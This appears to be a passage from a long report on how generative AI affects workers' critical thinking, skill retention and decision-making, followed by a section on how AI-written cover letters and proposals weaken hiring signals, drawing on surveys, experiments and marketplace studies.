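The consultants knew that researchers were watching them, and one of their problems was designed to mislead GPT-4. Neither is true of an ordinary day at work. Researchers have mostly studied how carefully people treat an AI's output on such days by asking them. Asking is cheap and covers many occupations, but people can only report what they notice and are willing to admit.

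### 319 workers and 936 tasks

The most informative of these surveys comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which sells AI assistants. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) recruited 319 people online who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had done with it, for a total of 936 usable examples. For each task, people said whether they had done any critical thinking and whether the AI had changed the effort involved in six mental activities, such as recalling facts or judging quality. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it alone, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

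People reported thinking critically in 555 of the examples, or 59%. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (the coefficient is −0.69). For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it on a task, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in oneself and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output, though both of these estimates are less certain. General trust in AI made no difference once the researchers had accounted for confidence on the particular task.

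This may partly be good sense, though it looks like overreliance. People are probably most confident in AI on tasks it does well, where checking matters least. One participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". Lee and colleagues didn't check whether any of the output was right, so they couldn't separate justified confidence from misplaced confidence. They also say their analysis doesn't establish causation. For example, someone who is good at a task may be both more confident in herself and quicker to see what is wrong with a draft.

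The written answers help explain why people don't check. In them, 83 of the 319 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, 44 lacked time and 58 found the output hard to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. A sales representative with a daily quota said they had little time to think about the results. More time might help that person, but it wouldn't help someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the output.

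People gave avoiding bad outcomes as a reason for thinking critically 116 times, and improving their skills only 13 times. Microsoft Research later summarised the survey as suggesting that people review output more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but Lee and colleagues warn that it could leave people out of practice, for the reason Bainbridge gave. If the bank's analyst checks only the largest loans, she misses the chance to practise her judgement on the small ones.

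### From producing to verifying

For five of the six mental activities, people reported less effort with AI in 69% to 79% of the examples where the activity was relevant. For the sixth, evaluation, they reported less effort in 55% and more effort in 16%. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into the work, and from doing a task to overseeing it. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said it tended to make things up to support his argument, so he had to spend time checking. Another participant found that adapting AI-written code to his existing code took more effort than writing the new code himself.

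Verifying is mental work, so the survey describes people who are still thinking. But neither a survey nor the models of skill decay can tell us whether checking correct answers is enough to maintain their old skills.

"Less effort" is also hard to interpret. A worker may have thought just as much but found it easier with help, or she may have thought less. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused needing less effort to use the AI with needing less effort to think critically, often when they were happy with its answer. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts. About 72% were under 35, and the requirement to use AI every week excluded anyone who had tried it and given up.

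### A questionnaire that became a test

A more widely quoted survey, *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), makes a stronger claim with weaker evidence. Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviewed 50 of them. Those who said they used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, and Gerlich attributes much of the link to cognitive offloading.

The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* reported that Gerlich had measured people's abilities with the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test with 50 questions. Gerlich's article also refers to Halpern scores, but the questionnaire printed at the end contains no problems to solve. Its eight items on critical thinking ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare several sources and how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. A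 high score could therefore reflect either careful thinking or a high opinion of one's own thinking.

The five items on offloading cover search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, but none mentions AI. One is about whether technology has made finding information faster and more convenient, and a person could strongly agree without having offloaded anything important. *PAUSE* treats it as an open question whether offloading to AI differs from a general dependence on technology, and these items can't separate the two.

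The article also gives two different sets of correlations for the same three pairs of measures, with no explanation for the difference. A correlation ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Pair of measures | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and cognitive offloading | +0.89 | +0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Cognitive offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

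AI use would account statistically for about 24% of the variation in critical-thinking scores if the correlation is −0.49, and about 46% if it is −0.68.

Gerlich acknowledged in *Correction* (2025) that another table, on how often people did things like reading and solving puzzles, was a copy of the table on critical thinking. He replaced the copy and said the conclusions were unaffected. But the new table's figures for education still match those in the critical-thinking table, which would almost never happen with two different measures.

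*Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a critique by the newsletter writer N. Pookins that raises some of these objections. Pookins objects that the survey measured beliefs instead of performance, that many of its questions overlap and that its sample is unrepresentative. Nearly half of the respondents (323 of 666) had a doctorate. Pookins also suspects that AI wrote the article, but that matters less than whether its measurements are sound.

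Gerlich lists the survey's reliance on self-reports as a limitation and calls for experiments. The survey gives some evidence that people who say they use AI a lot also describe themselves as less careful with information, but no direct evidence about how well they reason.

### Four days without a chatbot

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four consecutive working days. They analysed the experiences of ten people: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Whenever participants felt the urge to use a model, they recorded what they had wanted to ask and how they planned to manage without it. They made 200 entries in all, and each gave an interview of about an hour afterwards.

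Participants found the four days uncomfortable. Choosing search terms felt like hard work, and several people had forgotten how long tasks take without help. They hesitated to ask colleagues, and one feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks others what he could easily look up. Two who did ask people found them more helpful than the AI. Some participants lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT polish her English emails to her professor, decided they didn't have to be perfect.

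Participants also reported benefits, saying they understood their work better when they had to build the reasoning themselves and felt that the result was their own. With time for fewer tasks, some thought harder about which skills their profession needed. The same graduate student concluded that she didn't need to learn to code unaided because she was a researcher, not a developer. Letting that skill go is reasonable if she is right about her career.

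All ten said that language models had impeded their skills. The developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it. An undergraduate said she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. By her account, she never learned to code on her own, while the developer may have lost his skills or never developed them.

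Nobody tested the participants' skills before, during or after the four days. Oh and colleagues advise against interpreting the difficulties as skill loss. In their view, people had reorganised their work around a tool, and that way of working fitted badly without it. People can struggle for this reason even if they have kept their skills.

The withdrawal was also short and participants knew when it would end, so some put tasks off until they got the models back. A longer withdrawal would have forced them to do those tasks without the models and shown whether they got used to it. All ten participants reported harm, but the researchers had chosen them for their heavy use and dependence, so this result doesn't suggest that most workers would report the same.

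### Writers who see AI as a rival

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) reports a larger survey of 403 professional writers, including journalists, copywriters and technical writers. The survey covered what they do to keep their skills, and how far they saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator. The largest group of writers scored high on both attitudes.

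The researchers asked writers how the effort they put into developing 21 skills, from finding a character's voice to persuading clients, had changed since AI arrived. They chose not to ask whether those skills had declined, because people may not notice a decline or may play it down. The average answer about effort was 4.59 on a seven-point scale. If the midpoint of 4 means no change, writers were on average putting in slightly more effort than before.

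Writers who saw AI more strongly as a rival reported more effort on every group of skills. Those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction. The results don't support the abstract's claim that collaboration comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", and the study didn't measure deterioration. Seeing AI as a collaborator had a slight positive link with overall effort on skills, which could easily be chance, and a clear positive link with effort on cognitive skills. Together, both attitudes, age, sex and education explained only 6.5% of the differences in effort between writers.

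Effort is also an uncertain measure of skill. A writer might work harder at storytelling because she is getting better at it, or because it no longer comes easily. Writers who already cared about their craft may also have been most likely to see AI as a threat, in which case the sense of rivalry didn't cause the effort.

The written answers are more useful because they show which skills people drop and why. A technical writer had stopped memorising style guides and left consistency checks to the AI. A healthcare copywriter said that an agency required her to use AI for formulaic work, so she put less energy into it. Others had given up on skills they had only partly developed, since the AI could fill the gaps. That last group should concern employers most, because people who stop halfway through learning a skill lack the years of experience that a skilled writer can still draw on after she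 stops practising, and they may never be able to judge the AI's version.

### Worry, and what answers can show

In a 2026 survey in the United States, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about AI and the loss of skills. About half of the 70-odd executives whom Boston Consulting Group polled in June 2026 were also worried. The firm sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when executives see a problem they need help with. Even a random sample of 70 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

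These figures don't measure how many people have lost a skill. A physician who reports worry may be thinking of her trainees, or of news reports about the Polish endoscopists. An executive mostly sees finished work, which the AI may have improved. Still, worry affects what people do. Staff who fear for their skills may welcome regular practice without AI, and executives who share the fear may pay for it.

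People can also tell researchers things that a test would miss, such as that they skip checks because of a quota or wait for the chatbot to come back instead of starting a task. They are much less reliable about their own ability. The pupils in the Turkish trial didn't recognise that they had learned less, and the people who answered law-school questions with AI overestimated their scores. *PAUSE*, whose tool relies on self-reports, points out that people whose critical thinking has decayed may also have lost the ability to notice the decline.

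Even if its answers are accurate, a single survey can't show whether heavy AI use or less critical thinking came first. Suppose half of the bank's analysts enjoy working through accounts and ask the assistant for two drafts a week, while the other half find it tedious and ask for eight. The first group probably reasoned more carefully about accounts before they had the assistant. A survey would find that heavy users think less critically, even if the assistant hadn't changed how anyone thinks. People who think less critically may use AI more, and a heavy workload could both lead people to use AI more and leave them less time to think.

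Some researchers have started to combine questionnaires with tests. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pairs a small survey, mostly of students, with a short reasoning test. It suggests that losing patience with difficult problems, similar to the loss of persistence in the fraction trials, may be a more important warning sign than using AI. It also warns that people who feel more efficient or confident after using AI aren't necessarily reasoning better by themselves. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), participants described how critically they used AI before they did a fact-checking task, so how the task went couldn't influence their answers. The bank could do the same by asking its analysts how they check drafts, then giving them a report with known errors. If those who said they check everything missed as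 many errors as the rest, the bank would have reason to give little weight to its next staff survey.

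## The argument for deciding rather than delegating

People who worry about losing skills to AI often conclude that AI should do the legwork while people make the decisions. This conclusion rests on four premises.

1. People keep their judgement by using it.
2. Checking an AI's work takes that same judgement.
3. An AI draft that arrives early fixes how a person sees the problem.
4. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to defend it.

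If all four hold, a person should frame the problem, form a view and make the final choice herself. She can delegate the rest, which in many jobs takes up most of the day: finding documents, tabulating figures, drafting, formatting and looking for objections.

The research on decay described earlier supports the claim that judgement needs practice, though little of it measured judgement itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier supports the claim about checking from his own experience in The Guardian's *Should You Use AI for a Task?* (2026). Schneier, who teaches public policy, says he can spot a fluent memo that makes no sense because he has spent years learning to write. His students haven't, and they tend to assume their ideas are good when the prose sounds confident.

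Fast Company's *Three things every leader must do to hold the line* adds that people may keep a skill but lose the will to use it. Its main example is the head of a legal-technology startup who made his staff consult ChatGPT before every meeting and hired and fired on its advice. This is one extreme case, so it can't show how common the problem is. The article's point about unwritten knowledge applies more widely. A manager may know how a particular board will react to a decision, or which compromises she would refuse, without having written it down. A model can use such facts if she supplies them, but she first has to realise that they matter, which she does while framing the problem.

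### Does an early draft fix the framing?

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested something close to this premise. They asked 393 American adults to play city councillors. In the scenario, a company that had contaminated the city's water offered the city $19 million to drop its lawsuits. Participants had to write an essay defending a decision to accept or refuse, using seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy.

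The researchers randomly gave people either 10 or 30 minutes. They also varied when people could use a GPT-4o chatbot that had all the documents. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how far to trust them, and lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
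|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while people given 30 minutes did better if they started alone. A reversal this large would very rarely happen by chance, although no single difference between the 30-minute groups was large enough to be sure of.

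In the 30-minute version, people who had the chatbot first and people who had it last both spent 20 minutes working alone. Compared with the matching 10-minute group, those who had it first added only 0.28 arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, while those who started alone added 1.80. A lack of material doesn't explain this, because people with continuous access saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in the chatbot's replies, but their essays contained only 4.42. An early answer may have fixed the chatbot-first group's view of the problem, or they may have felt that they were nearly finished.

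People who used the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never used it, but their essays were less one-sided. Some had argued only against the offer until the chatbot gave them points in favour of it. This is a reason to consult the AI after forming a view, rather than avoid it altogether.

The scoring counted arguments and didn't judge whether the decision was wise. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so someone who starts with the AI probably won't notice what she has missed.

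### One decision made two ways

Suppose an analyst at a bicycle maker has to advise whether to drop its brake supplier. Over the past year, 9 of the supplier's 40 deliveries were late. The contract lets the bicycle maker leave if more than 15% are late.

She could upload the delivery records and the contract and ask the AI what to do. A minute later, she would have a memo that recommends dropping the supplier, notes that 22.5% of deliveries were late and names two other suppliers. Every figure would be right, and she would tidy the wording and send it.

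Or she could start by writing down what the decision depends on. Dropping the supplier only helps if another one would deliver on time, so she needs to know why the brakes came late. She remembers people on the production line complaining about last-minute design changes. She asks the AI to match the deliveries against her company's change orders, and finds that the company had changed 10 of the 40 orders at short notice. Seven of those 10 came late, compared with 2 of the other 30, or about 7%.

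She checks the nine late orders against the emails and writes down her provisional view that the company should keep the supplier and stop changing orders late. Then she asks the AI for the best argument against it. It replies that relying on one supplier for brakes is risky whatever caused the delays. She decides to recommend keeping the supplier and approving a second one for a fifth of the orders, and the AI drafts the memo.

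| Step | Delegating the decision | Keeping the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | AI | Analyst, 10 min |
| Supply the records and request the work | Analyst, 5 min | Analyst, 5 min |
| Tabulate the deliveries | AI | AI |
| Check the figures that matter | Nobody | Analyst, 10 min |
| Form a provisional view | AI | Analyst, 15 min |
| Find the case against it | Nobody | AI, with 10 min for the analyst to read and weigh it |
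| Make the final choice | AI | Analyst, 5 min |
| Write the memo | AI, with 15 min for the analyst to read and edit it | AI, with 10 min for the analyst to read and edit it |
| Analyst's time | 20 min | 65 min |

Keeping the decision takes her an extra 45 minutes, which costs the company $45 if her time costs $60 an hour. If wrongly dropping a good supplier would cost $45,000 in delays and retooling, the extra time is worth the money if it prevents one such mistake in 1,000 decisions. For a $450 order of office chairs, it would have to prevent a total loss one time in ten. These figures are invented and leave out the value of the practice she gets, but they show why the advice suits a few large decisions better than many small ones.

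The AI might well have found the pattern itself if it had seen the change orders, or if she had asked why the brakes were late instead of what to do about it. Her advantage came from having heard the complaints, and it would shrink if the company recorded complaints where the AI could read them. She would still be better placed to defend the advice, because she could tell the production director why the deliveries were late.

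### Rules for drawing the line

Schneier's rule, which he credits to the AI researcher Daniel Meissler, is to ask whether a task is more like work or the gym. Someone whose job is to move heavy things should use a forklift, but it makes no sense to have a robot lift weights for you at the gym. The rule favors using AI when a task just has to get done and nobody cares how, provided that the AI is reliable and secure and that you can correct its mistakes. It favors doing the task yourself when the point is what you gain from doing it. Schneier counts the policy memos he assigns his students as gym tasks, since the world doesn't need more policy memos.

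He gives his students this speech in every class, and they still use AI because they are overworked and fear looking worse than classmates who use it. Like going to the gym, doing the work without AI takes willpower, and nobody pays them for it. A rule that depends on willpower will probably work no better in an office with deadlines.

Another difficulty is that few tasks are purely work or purely learning, as a reader notes in a comment below the essay on Schneier's website. A programmer who tracks down a bug also learns how the code works. The supplier memo is work because the company needs an answer, but writing it also teaches the analyst to judge suppliers. The rule is easier to apply to individual steps than to whole tasks. Formatting the memo is plainly work, while working out why the brakes were late is both work and learning.

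The blogger Andy Masley draws the line with a list. In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, Masley argues that there is no fixed amount of thinking to do, so people who hand some of it to a machine can think about something else. Masley still considers it bad to outsource thinking in five cases:

- It builds tacit knowledge that you will need later.
- It expresses care for someone, or your presence with them.
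- It is a valuable experience in itself.
- Faking it would deceive somebody.
- It is vital to get right, and you don't fully trust whoever would do it for you.

The analyst's decision meets at least two of these conditions. She will need to understand suppliers next year, and a mistake would be expensive. If her director believes the recommendation reflects her own judgement, sending the AI's version may also deceive him.

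In *Outsourcing thinking*, the blogger Erik Johannes accepts nearly all of the list but believes it covers far more of life than Masley thinks. He especially disputes the idea that people can hand over the boring parts and keep the interesting ones. As a piano student, he wanted to improvise jazz but kept playing the same few phrases. A tutor told him to learn many tunes by heart, because improvisers build new music from pieces of old music. Similarly, he says, if a chatbot did all the administration on his research project, he would have more time for research but a weaker basis for the big decisions.

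Johannes concludes that we always lose something when we automate a process. Even if that's true, doing a task by hand has drawbacks too, so we still have to decide which tasks to automate. The possible loss is a good reason to ask what a dull task teaches before giving it up. A newcomer who tabulates a year of deliveries by hand might discover that the recorded date is when the warehouse scanned the box, not when the lorry arrived. Someone who already knows this can leave the table to the AI.

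### When the AI has the better judgement

If an AI judges better than the person using it, giving that person the final say can make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Riva and colleagues cited. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combinations did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, and 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI.

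People sometimes give an AI's advice too little weight and sometimes too much. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a group at MIT that studies the digital economy, describes radiologists working with an AI that was more accurate than most of them. They gave its assessments too little weight, and on average it didn't make them more accurate. It helped when it was confident, but when it was uncertain they did worse than without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Accuracy fell even among experienced radiologists, though by less.

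Some newer experiments are more favourable to keeping people involved. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs got 81.7% of quiz questions right. People alone got just over a third right, and choosing the team's best AI for each question would have given about three-quarters. But people contributed mostly by choosing which AI to believe, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked cases that a court may decide because the defendant never responded. Reviewers with AI generally did better than either reviewers or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

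Feedback on how decisions turned out may explain part of the difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the right answers as they went along. With that feedback, human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (+0.12 standard deviations), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17). The evidence is tentative, and no study varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. But the idea is plausible, since nobody can learn when to overrule an AI without seeing who was right, and the bicycle analyst may have to wait a year to see that.

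In a different arrangement, a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that is the decision, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated this using more than 41,000 real decisions from 10 datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake news. In every dataset, the arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

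The arrangement worked because people tend to stick with their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with it 71% of the time. The arrangement did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received it as advice. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. The arrangement takes a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases.

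This supports forming a view before seeing the AI's, but not the rule that the same person should always make the final choice, because in this system someone who disagrees with the AI hands the decision to a colleague. In datasets where people advised by the AI did worse than the AI alone, the system narrowed the gap, but simply following the AI could still be more accurate where it was far better than people.

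The remaining argument is about accountability. The same study points out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses. But a person can sometimes answer for a decision without making it. A manager can defend a policy of following an AI's recommendations on routine reorders by showing that the AI has made fewer mistakes than her staff. She needs judgement to choose that policy, decide which cases fall outside it and notice when the AI's record gets worse. As AI improves, the decisions worth keeping will increasingly be about when to rely on it.

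### Lapsed skills, faster rivals and scheduled practice

Some skills deserve to lapse. This is compatible with the argument for deciding, which is about protecting judgement rather than every skill that once came with it. Gutoreva and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people set goals, interpret context and make the choices that depend on values, while AI searches for patterns and rapidly combines information. They also want explicit rules, such as requiring the AI to justify its answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

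It is hard to know which skills the judgement depends on. Johannes's jazz tunes looked like something he could skip. A company could test whether tabulating records matters by giving analysts who no longer do it a table with a planted mistake. If they catch the mistake as often as analysts who still tabulate by hand, the company can let the skill lapse.

Competitors who delegate are also faster. In the time the bicycle analyst takes to make one decision, a rival could make three. If she faced 30 supplier questions a day, making every decision herself would add more than 22 hours of work. Zhi and colleagues found that, with a 10-minute deadline, people who started alone wrote worse essays than those who started with the chatbot. When time is short enough, thinking first gives a worse result as well as a slower one.

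Fast Company replies that managers set many of these deadlines themselves. If only a machine could meet a deadline, staff who defer to it haven't really chosen to. The article recommends protecting time for thought and rewarding good decisions as well as quick output, for example by counting how often people correctly overrule the AI. That count can mislead, because someone who constantly overrules the AI will sometimes be right. The article also says that a model's unaided answer will closely resemble what competitors get from the same prompt. This gives a company a commercial reason to think for itself about unusual decisions, but not about routine ones, where matching competitors does no harm. If a rival's delegated decisions are just as good, the only remaining benefit of the extra time is the skill that staff keep, which the rival may never need.

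Finally, people don't have to practice during live work. Pilots use simulators, and Schneier's gym comparison also fits, since people go to the gym after work. The company could let the AI handle supplier decisions and have its analysts work through old cases every Friday. Because the company already knows how those cases turned out, the analysts would get feedback in an afternoon that would take a year with live decisions.

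Practice on old cases answers the worry about skill well, and for frequent, routine decisions it may be the better plan. It is a weaker answer to the rest of the argument. An analyst who trained on Friday can still accept the AI's framing on Monday, and she can't explain a recommendation she never thought through. Old cases also come with the relevant facts in a folder, whereas she had overheard the fact that mattered about the brakes. And practice away from live work is easy to cancel in a busy week.

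### Trials of designs that protect thinking

If telling people to think for themselves doesn't work, software might prompt them to. The guided tutor in the Turkish school did this by withholding answers, but *Designing Against Deskilling* notes that this can discourage weaker learners and that some people get around it. An employee could open another chatbot, for example. The paper's researchers therefore left the answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them.

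In August 2026, the researchers had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems with an AI assistant and then do six new ones without it. The assistant gave hints by default and a full answer only on request. After each problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. It covered how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Others earned points for independence: 10 for a correct answer reached alone or with hints, 5 after asking for an intermediate result and 1 after asking for the full answer.

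| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for the full answer on a given problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). It worked mainly by making people less likely to ask repeatedly. People who had just asked for an answer did so again on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it.

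The points had no clear effect on either outcome. People with points used the assistant less overall but still mostly asked it for full answers. The points had no cash value, so the trial doesn't show that a cash bonus would fail.

The benefit of feedback is also less certain than it sounds. The researchers had predicted that feedback would help and tested only for an effect in that direction. The two-sided 95% confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, where a ratio of 1 means no effect. People who received feedback did about as well as those who never had AI, so feedback may have prevented a loss without producing a gain. The test came straight after practice, and nobody knows whether employees would still read such messages after a month.

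*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Microsoft researchers that was closer to office work. In it, 297 American workers wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work for a client. For the first brief, about half had to specify its message, reader and purpose, and then choose how to break the task down, before the AI wrote anything. The others used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second brief.

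People who answered the questions took 27.8 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.4 for those who didn't. An AI judge, scoring from 1 to 4, rated their briefs 0.09 points higher, or about 0.29 standard deviations. Human raters, who saw a fifth of the briefs, put the difference at 0.44 points. On the second brief, both groups took about 11 minutes, and those who had answered the questions still did slightly better and gave the AI clearer instructions. If that advantage lasted, people would need to spend the extra 11 minutes only once, but both briefs were written in the same session, so the results don't show whether it lasts.

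Three days later, 65% of those who had answered the questions could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Recalling a topic is an easy test, though, and only 159 people returned for this part. The trial shows that framing a task carefully helps people direct an AI, but because participants never had to work without one, it doesn't show whether careful framing preserves what they can do alone.

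Participants who had to answer the questions found the work more demanding, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful, even though their briefs were better. On the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted in much of the task's wording as their instructions, despite a £20 bonus for the best briefs. Many people would probably skip the questions if they had the choice.

More friction isn't always better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, showed 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before the final assessment, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed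 plans, and those who considered changes accepted the most. Chance couldn't easily explain that difference, but it could explain the other differences in overreliance, so the trial doesn't show that either exercise is better than none. Doing both was no better than examining assumptions alone.

Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, but those who answered them accepted more flawed plans. An employer that chose between such tools by asking staff which they preferred could therefore pick the worse one. It would do better to plant a few errors in the work and count how many of those errors staff catch with each tool. It could also ask the analyst to write down the question and her provisional view before she opens the assistant, and to attach both to her memo. This would take a few minutes and need no special software, and her director could see what she thought before the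 AI answered.

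## Why applications and take-home tests reveal less than they did

A director can ask her own analysts what they thought before they used an AI assistant, but an employer choosing between strangers has to judge them by the work they submit. How good that work is matters less than who else could have produced it.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an employer learns something from a letter or a test only if weaker candidates find it harder to produce. Suppose an interview at a bank is worth $200 to any applicant. A letter tailored to the bank's lending takes two hours for someone who understands credit and ten for someone who doesn't. If they value their time at $30 an hour, the letter costs the first person $60 and the second $300. Only people who understand credit will write one, so the bank can interview everyone who does.

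An AI assistant cuts the cost of a tailored application letter to about a dollar, so every applicant sends one. If 20 of a bank's 100 applicants understand credit, a tailored letter used to identify those 20 because only they sent one. Now all 100 send tailored letters, which may be better than ever, but the chance that any given sender understands credit is one in five. The bank could have worked that out without reading the letters.

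Employers also used cover letters to judge interest, because few people spend an evening writing to a company they don't want to join. In Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead* (2026), the economist Judd Kessler calls AI-written letters "cheap talk", a term in economics for claims that take no effort to make.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is a marketplace for short online jobs, where people apply with a price and a brief written proposal. The site records almost everything an employer sees and roughly how long each applicant spent applying. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, which includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the applicant had read the job description and responded to its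 details. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same person got no marks for tailoring to the job.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the site's own AI writing tool |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Did people who spent longer write higher-scoring proposals? | Yes | Yes without the site's tool, but the reverse with it |
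| Did higher scores predict a five-star result among people hired? | Yes | No |

Before ChatGPT, applicants spent less than a minute and a half on average reading the job description and writing the proposal. On jobs with bids between $30 and $250, employers would still pay noticeably more for someone who had taken care. Galdin and Silbert argue that employers valued this care as a sign that the applicant would do the job well. People who spent longer on an application were more likely to complete the job with a top rating.

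Proposals' scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one. But the difference no longer helped them predict who would do the job well. The later sample of hired workers is much smaller, though large enough to rule out a link between tailoring and job performance as strong as the earlier one. Employers still paid extra for tailored proposals, perhaps out of habit.

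To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, most of the harm fell on strong candidates. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Ratings, country and other visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had to rely mostly on price. Good workers tended to have slightly higher costs and couldn't always match the lowest bids. Average wages fell by 5%, and employers came out slightly ahead because the savings more than made up for hiring weaker workers.

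That 19% fall comes from a simulation that assumes proposals lose all their value and AI changes nothing else about the market. Nobody has observed such a fall, and in the real data proposals kept some of their influence on employers.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what happened after the same site introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. It covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, and measures tailoring by how closely the words of a letter matched those of the job description. Only people on certain membership plans had the tool, so those without it served as a comparison group. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it gave the most help to people who had previously written generic letters. Applicants sent more than three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute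 of clicking the tool's button.

The link between tailoring a letter and hearing back from an employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by about 70% for letters written with the tool, but also by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers had probably begun to discount good letters in general. An applicant who writes her own letter therefore loses some of the benefit of tailoring it when other people use AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* calls a tailored letter a prerequisite rather than something that sets a candidate apart.

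Employers paid more attention to past work instead. The link between an applicant's reputation score on the site and hearing back grew by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. This is consistent with the simulation, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people, and the simulated fall in hiring was only 1.5%. But it also suggests that hiring on the site still worked in the first few months, with the help of public reviews that most employers don't have.

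### Letters for full-time jobs

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. They gave some of the students, chosen at random, ChatGPT and a short lesson in using it. Recruiters from the four companies then graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

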